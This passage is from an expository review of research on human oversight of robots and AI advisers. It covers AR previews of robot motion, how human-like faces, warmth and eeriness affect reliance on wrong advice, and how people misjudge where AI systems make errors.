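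Participants in virtual reality reported a higher workload, mainly because they felt more physical effort and time pressure. In the detailed results, trust ratings depended on the robot's reliability and did not differ significantly between virtual reality and the screen, although the dissertation's abstract reports higher trust in virtual reality.

Rodriguez does report better "trust calibration" in virtual reality. He measured the share of packages on which people quickly followed the robot without using the scanner, and treated their trust as well calibrated if that share matched the robot's reliability. If the robot is right on 18 of 24 packages, someone who quickly follows it without scanning on any 18 counts as perfectly calibrated, even if those 18 include all six that the robot got wrong.

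The two groups also differed in ways that make the comparison uncertain. On the screen, people clicked a button to open the scanner, so the software recorded each use directly. In virtual reality, the software inferred use when the scanner stayed near the centre of a person's view for two seconds, so it would have missed anyone who looked from the corner of their eye. Participants had also signed up separately for the screen or virtual-reality version, and those in virtual reality were much more likely to own a headset. The groups did not differ significantly in their ability to reject wrong packages, which is the ability that matters most to an overseer.

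### When the robot departs from its preview

In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm didn't move after the previews. Participants judged only the plan, so the results don't show how well a preview prepares people for what a robot then does. A preview can be wrong about the position of the arm, the objects around it or the robot's later decisions.

The simplest problem is alignment, as some participants noticed that the virtual arms did not sit exactly on top of the real one. If a headset's estimate of direction is off by one degree, an arm two metres away appears 3.5 cm from its true place, enough to make a narrow miss look like a collision or the reverse. The HoloLens also drew virtual arms in front of real blocks that should have hidden them, which removes one of the few depth cues in a still picture. A wearer can recover some of the depth information by walking around.

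A preview may also leave something out. The monitor showed only what the depth camera had recorded. If a robot plans its path from the same scan, a block that the camera missed will be absent from both the plan and the preview, so the path will look clear to the overseer. In the headset, she sees the real block in the way of the virtual arm. A planner can check for collisions with the objects in its own map, so a human check is most useful when that map is wrong. The overseer can notice such an error only if her view includes the real scene.

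Even an accurate scan goes out of date if someone moves a block between the preview and the movement, or if the robot pushes one aside. Rosen and colleagues' preview showed a sequence of arm positions, so it could not have shown a cup slipping from the gripper. A more elaborate simulation could, but only with the right values for the cup's weight and surface friction. With the wrong values, it could show the overseer a convincing picture of a secure grip when the cup will actually slip.

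Baxter's planner worked out the entire path before the arm moved, so there was a complete path to show. A learned policy, a model trained to choose movements from camera images and other sensor data, may instead choose a fraction of a second of movement at a time, using new sensor data for each choice, so it has no complete path to display. Software can predict one by running the policy in a simulation, but each predicted movement changes the simulated image from which the policy chooses the next, so small errors can build up. If each choice in the preview had a 99% chance of matching what the robot will do, independently of the others, the entire preview would be right about 90% of the time for 10 choices, but only about 37% of the time for 100.

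The policy may also act differently on two runs from the same starting point. If it goes around a block on the left in 70% of runs and on the right in 30%, a single preview shows only one of these routes. Drawing 20 simulated runs at once would show both, though the preview would look less like a real arm. Updating a short preview every second would reduce how much error builds up, but would leave the overseer less time to react.

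These departures limit how much a better preview can help. In a hypothetical set of 50 movements that would end in a collision, the previewed path itself hits something in 30, and in the other 20 an object shifts or the arm leaves the path. An overseer who spots 81% of the collisions visible in the preview catches about 24 of the 50. Even a perfectly lifelike preview would reveal only those 30. If a reassuring preview leads her to stop watching the arm, she may catch fewer collisions overall than she would have without it.

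The robot's controller can keep the arm close to the previewed path by measuring the arm's position and stopping it when it is more than, say, 2 cm away. A tight limit would often interrupt a learned policy that was reacting sensibly to something new, while a loose one would let the arm stray into a block. But the overseer would know how far the arm could move from its path before stopping. The preview could then show all the space the arm might enter, instead of a single lifelike arm, and she would only have to check whether anything was in that space.

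## AI advisers given a human face, voice or manner

The PR2 robot's gaze helped people because it pointed to where they would have to act. An AI adviser's face usually has nothing comparable to point to. If the adviser recommends paying an invoice, its eyes, voice and friendly phrasing rarely depend on whether the recommendation is right, but they could still lead people to accept wrong advice. Many experiments have measured only how much people trust the adviser, which can change without changing what people do.

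### A car with a name, and advisers that got worse

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), the psychologists Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others sat in the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a female voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless car to drive competently, although both drove the same way. The researchers also staged a crash that was another driver's fault, and people blamed the self-driving car less when it had a name and a voice.

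The experiment shows that a name and a voice can raise trust. It does not show whether they make people overlook errors, because the crash was not the car's mistake and there was no error to catch.

*Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain. When the advisers also behaved as a person might to win back trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. This last result suggests that a plain computer can keep much of the same trust through its manner alone.

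### When trust should survive an error

Whether resilient trust helps depends on how strongly an error suggests that the adviser is faulty. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own. Nine-tenths of advisers like hers are sound and give wrong advice 10% of the time. The other tenth are failing and give wrong advice half the time. After one error, the odds that her adviser is sound fall from 9:1 to 9:5, because a failing adviser is five times as likely to err. If she keeps following its advice, she can expect to be right about 76% of the time, which is still better than working alone. After two errors in a row, the odds are 9:25 and her expected accuracy falls to about 61%, which is worse than working alone.

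She should therefore forgive one error but not two in a row. A face and a voice don't change these odds. They improve her decisions if they stop her from abandoning a good adviser after one error, but if they keep her relying on it after the second, she does worse than she would alone. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments the advice kept getting worse, so the trust participants kept was increasingly misplaced.

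The example also assumes that she finds out about each error. Overseers often don't, and then her trust survives whatever the adviser looks like.

### Having a face and having a realistic one

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of the Inclusion and Realism of Human-Like Faces on User Experiences in Interfaces* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) combined the results of 25 studies of screen characters. Adding a character to an interface had a larger effect than making the character behave more realistically. The effects were larger on people's opinions than on their behaviour, such as how well they did a task.

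Even adding a face had a small effect, explaining about 2.5% of the variation in results. That is a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation between people who see a face and people who don't. An experiment with two separate groups needs about 150 people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The characters in those studies were primitive by current standards, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a lifelike avatar. It is still useful for judging recent experiments, several of which were too small to detect such an effect.

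### Three advisers with photographs and names

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested human-likeness with advice that was often wrong. Participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each judged 50 profiles. Depending on the task they were given, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each profile, participants gave an answer, read the predictions and explanations of three AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right about exactly 35 of the 50 profiles.

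Some participants saw plain AI advisers, while the others saw advisers with a photograph of a face, a name and a conversational tone. A separate check showed that this design increased anthropomorphism. People found the human-like advisers' way of speaking more human and were more inclined to credit them with intentions and with emotions or a personality. However, the design had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance.

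The table shows how often participants switched to the answer given by the majority of the AIs when their own first answer conflicted with it. The figures for wrong advice are calculated from the published rates at which participants kept their own correct answers.

| Task | Wrong advice followed, plain AIs | Wrong advice followed, human-like AIs | Right advice followed, plain AIs | Right advice followed, human-like AIs |
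|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62% | 57% | 65% | 64% |
| Reoffending | 32% | 26% | 43% | 46% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% | 48% | 55% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the groups had only 27 to 31 people each. A single task had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, or 22 to 28 percentage points for wrong advice. If a face had made people accept 15 points more wrong advice in one task, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

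A rough calculation from the published averages, combining the three tasks for a more precise estimate, suggests that people followed wrong advice about three points less often when the advisers were human-like. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points less often to seven points more often. Photographs, names and a chatty tone therefore probably didn't make over-reliance much worse in these tasks, though a small increase remains possible. Tsuchiya and Baba reused the plain-AI group from an earlier part of their research and recruited new people for the human-like version, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

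Only two of the 30 questionnaire comparisons showed significant differences, and chance alone would produce one or two. In the income task, people with human-like advisers felt more strongly that they had made the decisions themselves, and in the dating task they thought the AI could save them more effort. Some individuals may have reacted more strongly than others. In the income task, those who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers switched answers more often, and one participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy".

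Agreement among the advisers mattered far more than their faces. When all three plain AIs made the same wrong prediction about income, people kept their own right answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI dissented. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating. Unlike in the used-car experiment, agreement was a useful cue here, because the AIs were more often right when they all agreed. But people who followed that cue were likely to be wrong when all three AIs were wrong.

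### Two lifelike avatars that contradict each other

Tsuchiya and Baba showed their advisers as photographs beside text, which leaves open whether a moving, life-sized figure has more influence. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, De Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) put two such figures in the same room. Participants wore a headset that adds graphics to a live view of their surroundings. They had three minutes to deactivate a device that flashed, vibrated and beeped, and the two avatars told them how.

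Both avatars represented the same actor, with voices altered to sound like twins. One was volumetric: a depth camera had recorded the actor in three dimensions, and software displayed the recording as a cloud of coloured points. The other was a computer-modelled character with the actor's facial expressions. The two avatars gave conflicting advice about which of two boxes to open, which cable to remove and how to reconnect a cable.

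The 21 participants rated the two avatars about equally trustworthy and did not consistently follow either one. Of the 19 people with usable recordings, only three opened a single box at the first disagreement. At the second, seven removed only the cable the modelled character named, four removed only the cable the volumetric avatar named, and eight removed both. At the third, eight followed the volumetric avatar and six followed the modelled character. Across all the contradictory steps, people followed the instruction they heard first 65% of the time. With a device beeping in front of them, they seem to have acted on the first instruction, whichever avatar gave it.

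The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings only if the difference was at least 0.64 standard deviations, about twice the effect that Yee and colleagues found for adding a face. The behavioural comparison was also insensitive, because at the last step at least 12 of the 14 people would have had to follow the same avatar before a standard test could rule out chance. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as evidence that the avatars had the same effect.

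A larger sample wouldn't have settled whether lifelike avatars increase over-reliance, because either set of instructions would have deactivated the device, so there was no wrong advice to accept. Both avatars were also highly realistic, so the study compared two ways of producing a lifelike person, not a lifelike person with a plain voice. The result about order may be the most useful one for designers, because when an overseer hears two conflicting recommendations under time pressure, their order could matter more than how either adviser looks.

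### Liking an adviser and following it

In these two experiments, neither ratings nor behaviour changed much. In others, only ratings changed. In a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, people reported more trust in advisers that looked more human. But according to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a review of research on eeriness and trust by Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), what people did with the advice depended mainly on how good it was.

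Researchers at Georgia Tech reported that people preferred personable agents but complied more with robotic ones, possibly because they assume a robotic agent is precise and isn't trying to please them. If so, making an adviser less human-like could increase over-reliance. Designers who use a flat, mechanical tone as a safety measure would therefore need to check that people don't take it as a sign of accuracy.

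A designer choosing between the two manners would need to know how often people followed each adviser when it was right and when it was wrong, because higher compliance, like higher trust, is not bad in itself.

### A warm chatbot that is wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a warm manner separately for right and wrong advice. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. For example, when asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, it answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants, which were the subject of a later and more famous study.

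About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

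People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. The effect was 0.72 in log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds of agreeing. For example, someone who accepted 50% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm one's. This is direct evidence that a friendly manner can increase over-reliance.

Warmth had nearly the same effect when the chatbot was right. The estimate was 0.66, which would raise acceptance from 50% to 66%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that estimate was statistically significant (p = 0.030, compared with 0.057 for right answers). But the difference between the two estimates is much smaller than its uncertainty, so the experiment gives no reason to think warmth has a special effect when a chatbot is wrong. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in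 general, without making them noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a real product. A warm manner may do less harm overall in a more accurate chatbot, but it would still lead overseers to catch fewer of the errors.

People with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate when it was wrong, even though they agreed with it more. Both can be true because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer might have picked another wrong one, so some of the extra agreement could have replaced other wrong answers. In many oversight tasks, an overseer can only accept or reject an output, so every additional acceptance of a wrong output is an additional mistake.

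The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers runs from hardly any change in the odds of agreeing to almost a fourfold increase. An experiment with this much noise would reliably detect only increases of about two and a half times or more, and the increase it found was smaller. Effects that narrowly reach significance in such experiments tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments.

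Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking varied mostly from person to person, and of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The extra agreement seems to have arisen from how people judged the evidence, rather than from inspecting less of it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who found conflicting sources sided with the friendly chatbot without realising why. Only seven participants mentioned its manner when asked how they had decided, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. This is consistent with an unconscious influence, but people may also have known that its manner played a minor part and not mentioned it.

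In this experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots agreed more with both right and wrong answers, so they were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The results therefore don't show whether high trust is desirable. People with more trust were also less likely to check other websites. The researchers measured trust after the questions, so people's experience with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

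### Whether an unsettling avatar makes people more careful

If a pleasant manner makes people more willing to accept an AI's advice, an unpleasant appearance might have the opposite effect. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots better the more human they look, until the robots look almost human and suddenly seem eerie. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Eeriness is a defect for a company that sells avatars, but it might help an overseer by putting her on her guard.

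Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies of eeriness and trust, of which 41 tested whether one affected the other. Seventeen reported a direct effect and 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on the circumstances, including ten that reported both. The other ten found that people felt uneasy but trusted the agent no less. These are counts of what researchers claimed, so they don't measure how large the effects were.

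Mathur and Reichling (2016) provided some of the strongest evidence for a direct effect. They showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much of $100 in virtual money they would entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to the nearly human faces that they found least likeable. The effect appeared whether or not the face looked cheerful, and again with a series of digitally blended faces.

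Dai and MacDorman (2021) showed 441 people a consultation with a virtual doctor, who appeared as a real person, an animation or something in between. Before the consultation, people found the 3D-animated doctor eerier than the real one or the cartoon, but eeriness had no significant effect on whether they intended to follow the doctor's advice. They were more willing to comply when the doctor was friendly and empathetic. Together with the warm chatbot findings, this suggests that designers concerned about over-reliance should pay at least as much attention to how an adviser talks as to how it looks.

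When eeriness lowers trust, people may reject more of what an AI proposes, right or wrong, without becoming more careful. For example, a finance manager might oversee an AI agent that gets ten payments in 100 wrong. If the agent has a pleasant avatar, she might approve 90% of the right payments and 70% of the wrong ones. If an eerie avatar makes her warier but no better at spotting errors, she might approve 75% of the right payments and 47% of the wrong ones. In every 100 payments, she would then stop about two more wrong ones and hold up about 13 more right ones.

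The studies in the review can't distinguish these possibilities. Forty-six of the 53 relied entirely on what people said about their trust, judgments or intentions. The other seven also recorded choices or actions, such as how much money people entrusted to a robot, but these don't show whether people could tell good advice from bad. None of the 53 measured trust objectively while people interacted with an agent in real time.

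Eeriness would also be an unreliable safeguard because it can fade quickly and does not affect everyone. In an experiment by Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano (2019), a robot with a blended face unsettled people at first, but they felt much less uneasy after it introduced itself in a two-minute recording. Tu and colleagues (2020) found that younger and middle-aged adults rated almost-human robots as less trustworthy, but people aged 60 to 87 did not. An overseer who works with an avatar every day would probably get used to it while the agent was still making mistakes.

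### Telling people that the adviser is artificial

A company can tell people that an adviser is artificial, in the hope that they will discount its human appearance. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. Some received it from a human doctor or psychotherapist, and the others from a hyper-realistic avatar of the same person, clearly identified as an AI assistant.

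The women trusted the avatar less than the human, rating it 5.08 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.73, a gap of half a standard deviation. They also rated its message as slightly less accurate, although both gave the same recommendation. But they were just as inclined to act on the avatar's recommendation. Their intention to book an appointment, find out more or recommend the service averaged 4.82 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human.

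The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale. A rough 95% confidence interval for the avatar's effect on intention runs from a quarter of a point lower to just under half a point higher, so a large average drop is unlikely.

The avatar's effect on intention, however, differed significantly between mammograms and psychotherapy. The published statistics imply that it raised intention by nearly half a point for one and lowered it by about a quarter of a point for the other, but the reported averages do not show which was which. Sartore and Signori conclude that people focus on the message when their own health is at stake. However, they did not measure how much the message mattered to each woman, and they had no low-stakes message for comparison.

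Sartore and Signori's result on eeriness is unclear. They state that the avatar seemed eerier than the human, but in their table the human has the higher average eeriness score (5.25 compared with 4.38). The statement and the scores are consistent only if a lower score means more eeriness, and they do not say whether it does.

The experiment does not show whether disclosure made a difference, because every woman who saw the avatar was told that it was artificial, and the researchers excluded those who could not correctly identify the source afterwards. To isolate the effect of the label, they would have needed a group that saw the same avatar without it. Sartore and Signori suggest that disclosure explains why their results differ from those of other research, in which AI sources that were not fully disclosed reduced people's intention to go for cancer screening. But those experiments may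 have differed from theirs in other ways.

The study also measured what the women intended to do rather than what they did, and the avatar's advice was sound. If the advice had been useless, the same result would have been worrying, because the women's lower trust would not have protected them from it.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants knew that their advisers were AIs, but many still gave up right answers when the AIs agreed with each other. Yazan and colleagues' participants knew that they were using a chatbot, but they still agreed more with the warm one. Disclosure evidently doesn't remove such influences, though it may reduce them. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same avatar, labelling it as artificial for only half of them, and making some of its advice wrong. If the label merely lowered people's opinion of the avatar, they would reject more of its advice, whether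 right or wrong. If it prompted them to check the advice, they would reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice.

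## What users expect of a system that looks or sounds human

A human appearance can affect oversight before a system has produced any output to review. It shapes people's expectations of what the system can do and where it will probably fail, and overseers use these expectations to decide what to check. The finance manager with 400 payments to approve before lunch can't open every invoice. If she expects the agent to struggle where a human bookkeeper would, she will spend her time on the complicated payments. She could then miss errors in the simple ones, even if she correctly judges every invoice she opens.

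### One assistant under different descriptions

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested how a short description of an assistant changes people's expectations and their later judgment of it. Participants planned a trip from Montreal by chatting with what they believed was a bot. The researchers had actually hired five customer-support workers to play the bot, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. The workers answered from a fixed list of flights and hotels and said they didn't have the information if asked about anything else. The workers did not know how the bot had been described to each participant.

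The descriptions varied in how competent and warm they made the bot sound. Psychologists consider these the main dimensions on which people judge each other. Some participants read that the bot was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm) or a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold). Others read that it was modelled after a "toddler" (warm but not competent) or an "inexperienced teenager" (neither). A control group read no description. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected the bot was human, which left 140.

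The table shows average ratings on five-point scales. The last row comes from 80 other people, who read a description but never used the bot.

| Rating | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try the bot (no conversation) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

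Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more willing to try a bot that sounded competent, but those who had used the bot were more inclined to continue if it had sounded incompetent. Both findings are based on stated intentions, and the researchers did not record whether people actually chose the bot or were still using it a month later.

The researchers explain the result with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. The averages fit this theory without anyone having to be disappointed. Even people who expected a competent bot rated it about half a point higher afterwards than before, while those who expected an incompetent one raised their rating by 1.6 points.

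By contrast, people who read a description of the bot as warm were more willing to cooperate with it and talked to it for about four minutes longer. They also tended to ask more questions about what it could do. Such questions could help an overseer discover a system's limits, though the experiment did not test this.

In a follow-up with 20 people per description, intention to continue averaged 4.42 when the bot was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. The scores for "young student" and "recent graduate" were about the same as for the professional. People who had read no description thought afterwards that the bot was about as competent as a recent graduate, so the toddler description got the best ratings but was the least accurate.

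This makes ratings after use a poor measure of a system's work. A manager told that her new agent is "like an apprentice" may rate it more highly than one told that it is "like a senior accountant", even if both agents make the same payments. Khadpe and colleagues infer that people forgive gaps in knowledge more easily when they expect little. But they did not vary the number of errors or measure how many people noticed, so it is unclear whether low expectations make people more vigilant or just more lenient.

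### What a robot's form suggests about its abilities

Khadpe and colleagues used only text, but a robot's body can also create expectations. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *FFAB*, used the term "form function attribution bias" for inferring what a robot can do from how it looks. A robot with hands seems able to grasp things, and one with ears seems able to hear.

People can usually judge what an animal or another person can see from where their eyes are. In a robot, the designer chooses the positions of the eyes and the cameras separately. A warehouse robot could have eyes painted on the front and its only camera on the gripper. A supervisor who stands in front of its face might assume that it has seen her and will stop. Whether or not she trusts the robot in general, she would overlook the danger that it hasn't seen her.

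A robot's human-like appearance might also affect how people explain its errors. According to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, people often treat robots' mistakes as deliberate, but researchers do not yet know whether this depends on how human the robot looks. A supervisor who thinks a robot took a strange route on purpose may look for the robot's reason instead of checking its sensors.

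Older research on virtual characters suggests that a human-like appearance can lead people to expect more than a character's behaviour delivers. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) reviews two examples. In 2020, Thaler and colleagues compared computer-controlled characters with avatars that copied a real person's facial movements. People found more human-looking characters more human, but also eerier. In 2003, Nowak and Biocca found that people felt a stronger sense of another person's presence with less human-looking avatars than with highly human-looking ones, possibly because the lifelike avatars raised expectations they did not meet. Neither result shows whether people became better or worse at catching a character's errors.

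Arora and colleagues' own experiment examined a smaller mismatch, in response time. A language model takes a couple of seconds to answer, while people in conversation usually leave gaps of about a fifth of a second. In virtual reality, 18 people talked to a character named Alex. During the delay, Alex made a thinking gesture, said "hmm", had a loading spinner above his head, or did nothing. Gestures made Alex seem more lifelike, while the spinner made him seem less human.

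The gesture and the spinner both correctly show that the system is busy, but someone who sees Alex tap his fingers may also think that he is weighing what to say. Part of the delay was spent transcribing the person's speech and generating a voice. An overseer who mistakes the pause for careful thought might expect a better answer than one who sees a spinner, though nobody in this experiment had to judge whether an answer was right.

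### Why people expect AI to struggle where they do

The most specific account of such expectations comes from economics. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people project human difficulty onto AI, so that a task that is hard for a person also seems hard for the system. In their model,

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

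where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly someone projects. If an invoice has a difficulty of 80 out of 100 for people but only 20 for the agent, a manager with a λ of 0.75 will put its difficulty for the agent at 65. The model treats human difficulty as a reasonable starting guess, on which people rely more when they know less about the AI.

Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. Suppose a capable bookkeeper gets 2% of simple invoices and 50% of very hard ones wrong, while a weak bookkeeper gets 20% and 80% wrong. A mistake on a simple invoice multiplies the odds that the bookkeeper is weak by 10, while a mistake on a very hard one multiplies them by only 1.6. This reasoning is sound for bookkeepers, but it misleads a manager who applies it to an AI agent if the agent's errors don't follow the same pattern.

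Dreyfuss and Raux tested the account with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people could solve it. That model is long obsolete, but the experiment studied what people expected of it.

The 911 participants who made predictions about ChatGPT gave it an 80% chance of success on average, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, and so were wrong about where the errors were. An overseer who can check only some of the work needs to know where the errors are. When participants predicted another person's answers, their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty, so they did not treat ChatGPT entirely like a person.

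People who then saw one of ChatGPT's answers also responded as the account predicts. They raised their estimates more after a success if the problem was hard for people, and lowered them more after a failure if it was easy for people. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux describes this as overreacting to both "hard successes and easy mistakes".

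### Checking hard payments when the errors are in easy ones

Suppose 100 of the manager's 400 payments are hard for people because they involve foreign currencies or partial refunds. The other 300 are simple one-line invoices. The agent gets 20 payments wrong, and the manager has time to check 100. To isolate the effect of which payments she checks, assume she recognises every error in them.

The table shows how many errors she can expect to catch if 18 of the 20 are in the easy payments, and how many if 18 are in the hard ones.

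| Payments she checks | 18 errors in easy payments, 2 in hard | 2 errors in easy payments, 18 in hard |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 hard ones | 2 | 18 |
| 100 easy ones | 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 hard and 50 easy | 4 | About 9 |
| 100 chosen at random from all 400 | 5 | 5 |

Checking only the hard payments works very well if the agent makes mistakes on the same kinds of payments as a bookkeeper would. If it doesn't, the manager approves 18 of the 20 wrong payments, even though she correctly judges every payment she opens. A clearer display of each invoice would not help her, because she never opens those 18.

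Her checks can also strengthen the mistaken expectation. She finds only two errors in 100 hard payments and infers that the agent does even better on the easy ones, so she expects fewer than eight errors in all 400. If she checked 50 easy payments at random, she would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 18 errors there, so even a modest number of checks where she expects no errors can reveal her mistake.

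### Whether users react more to easy mistakes

Projection can also make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents conversations with Dewey, a parenting chatbot that gives expert-checked answers but sometimes misunderstands the question. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. For example, when a user asked which car seat to buy, one useless answer explained where to install a car seat, while another discussed baby food brands. Other parents had rated such pairs as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be more likely to make the first kind of mistake.

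Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than parents who saw the more reasonable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it in the following three weeks. Since most of Dewey's answers were useful, parents in the first group may have rejected a good source because its mistakes looked stupid by human standards.

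A more recent experiment did not find a clear effect of this kind on reliance. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test with 577 US adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

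Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Easy errors lowered participants' stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

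The projection account predicts that users will adjust their bids to the difficulty of the problems the system gets wrong, but they clearly adjusted only to the number of errors. This is weaker evidence against projection than it seems, because the sample may have been too small to detect the effect. Anthis and colleagues had planned it to detect differences of about five cents. In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by only about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, which is about 2.5 cents of a 50-cent reward.

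The bids also responded weakly to the error rate itself. Someone who wanted to maximise her expected earnings, and assumed that the tool would keep succeeding as often as it had so far, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Participants' bids dropped by six. But participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have had reason to doubt that the earlier success rate would apply.

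The main comparison used average bids, so it can't show whether people learned where the tool made errors, which is what an overseer most needs to know. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in her average. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters may be how clearly users see a system's pattern of errors, whether or not the pattern is human. People rely on calculators without hesitation, for instance, because a calculator's abilities are easy to predict, though unlike a person's.

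### Which remedies correct expectations

Modest descriptions lower users' expectations, but Khadpe and colleagues' results don't show that the lower expectations are more accurate. Their bot performed as well as a trained person, so comparing it to a toddler made expectations less accurate. They suggest describing the bot as competent to attract users, then having it say early on that it is still learning, but they did not test this.

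The evidence for removing human features is stronger. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 mathematics problems to a random person or an AI, and showed them after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

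One experiment presented an AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and to others as a "black box", with instructions that avoided describing it as an agent. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten easy and ten hard problems. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group. Giving the AI every problem would solve about 13.2 of the 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

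The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI, and in this task lower trust alone could have improved their choices. The AI trailed people by 12 percentage points on easy problems but led by 43 on hard ones. Someone who became equally pessimistic about the AI on both kinds of problem could stop giving it the easy ones and still give it the hard ones, without learning where it was weak.

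Two findings suggest that lower trust was not the only cause of the difference in over-use. The difference remained after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for people's initial beliefs, and people who worked with the black box were less likely to assume that an AI good at one type of problem was good at the other. A stronger test would add a task at which the AI is slightly better than people, where a general loss of trust would lead to worse choices.

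The increase in the share of people who chose the best policy also comes from a sample of only 117. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box reduced over-use but did not significantly increase that share. Many of those 309 participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. The researchers then told the group of 117 that one set of problems was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. An overseer may similarly need her payments sorted into meaningful types before she can learn from experience which types the agent gets wrong.

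Seeing errors had mixed effects. It rightly lowered bids for the less reliable diagram tool, but it also drove parents away from a chatbot that was usually useful. Even after 60 problems, a third of Morgan's users still gave it work that people did better. These users saw only the results of whoever they had chosen, much as the manager sees errors only in the payments she opens. As with the choice of display, feedback helps most when it covers cases people would not have looked at themselves.

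None of these researchers tested the most direct remedy, telling users where a system tends to fail. Dreyfuss and Raux propose simple disclaimers about patterns of performance, and Anthis and colleagues leave the idea to future work. Such information is more specific than the general warnings that gave partial protection in Vicente and Matute's experiments. If the manager learned that her agent gets 6% of simple invoices wrong and 2% of complicated ones, she could move her 100 checks to the simple invoices and expect to catch six errors instead of two. Someone would have to measure those rates again whenever the agent's model changed, because the new model might fail on different kinds of invoices.

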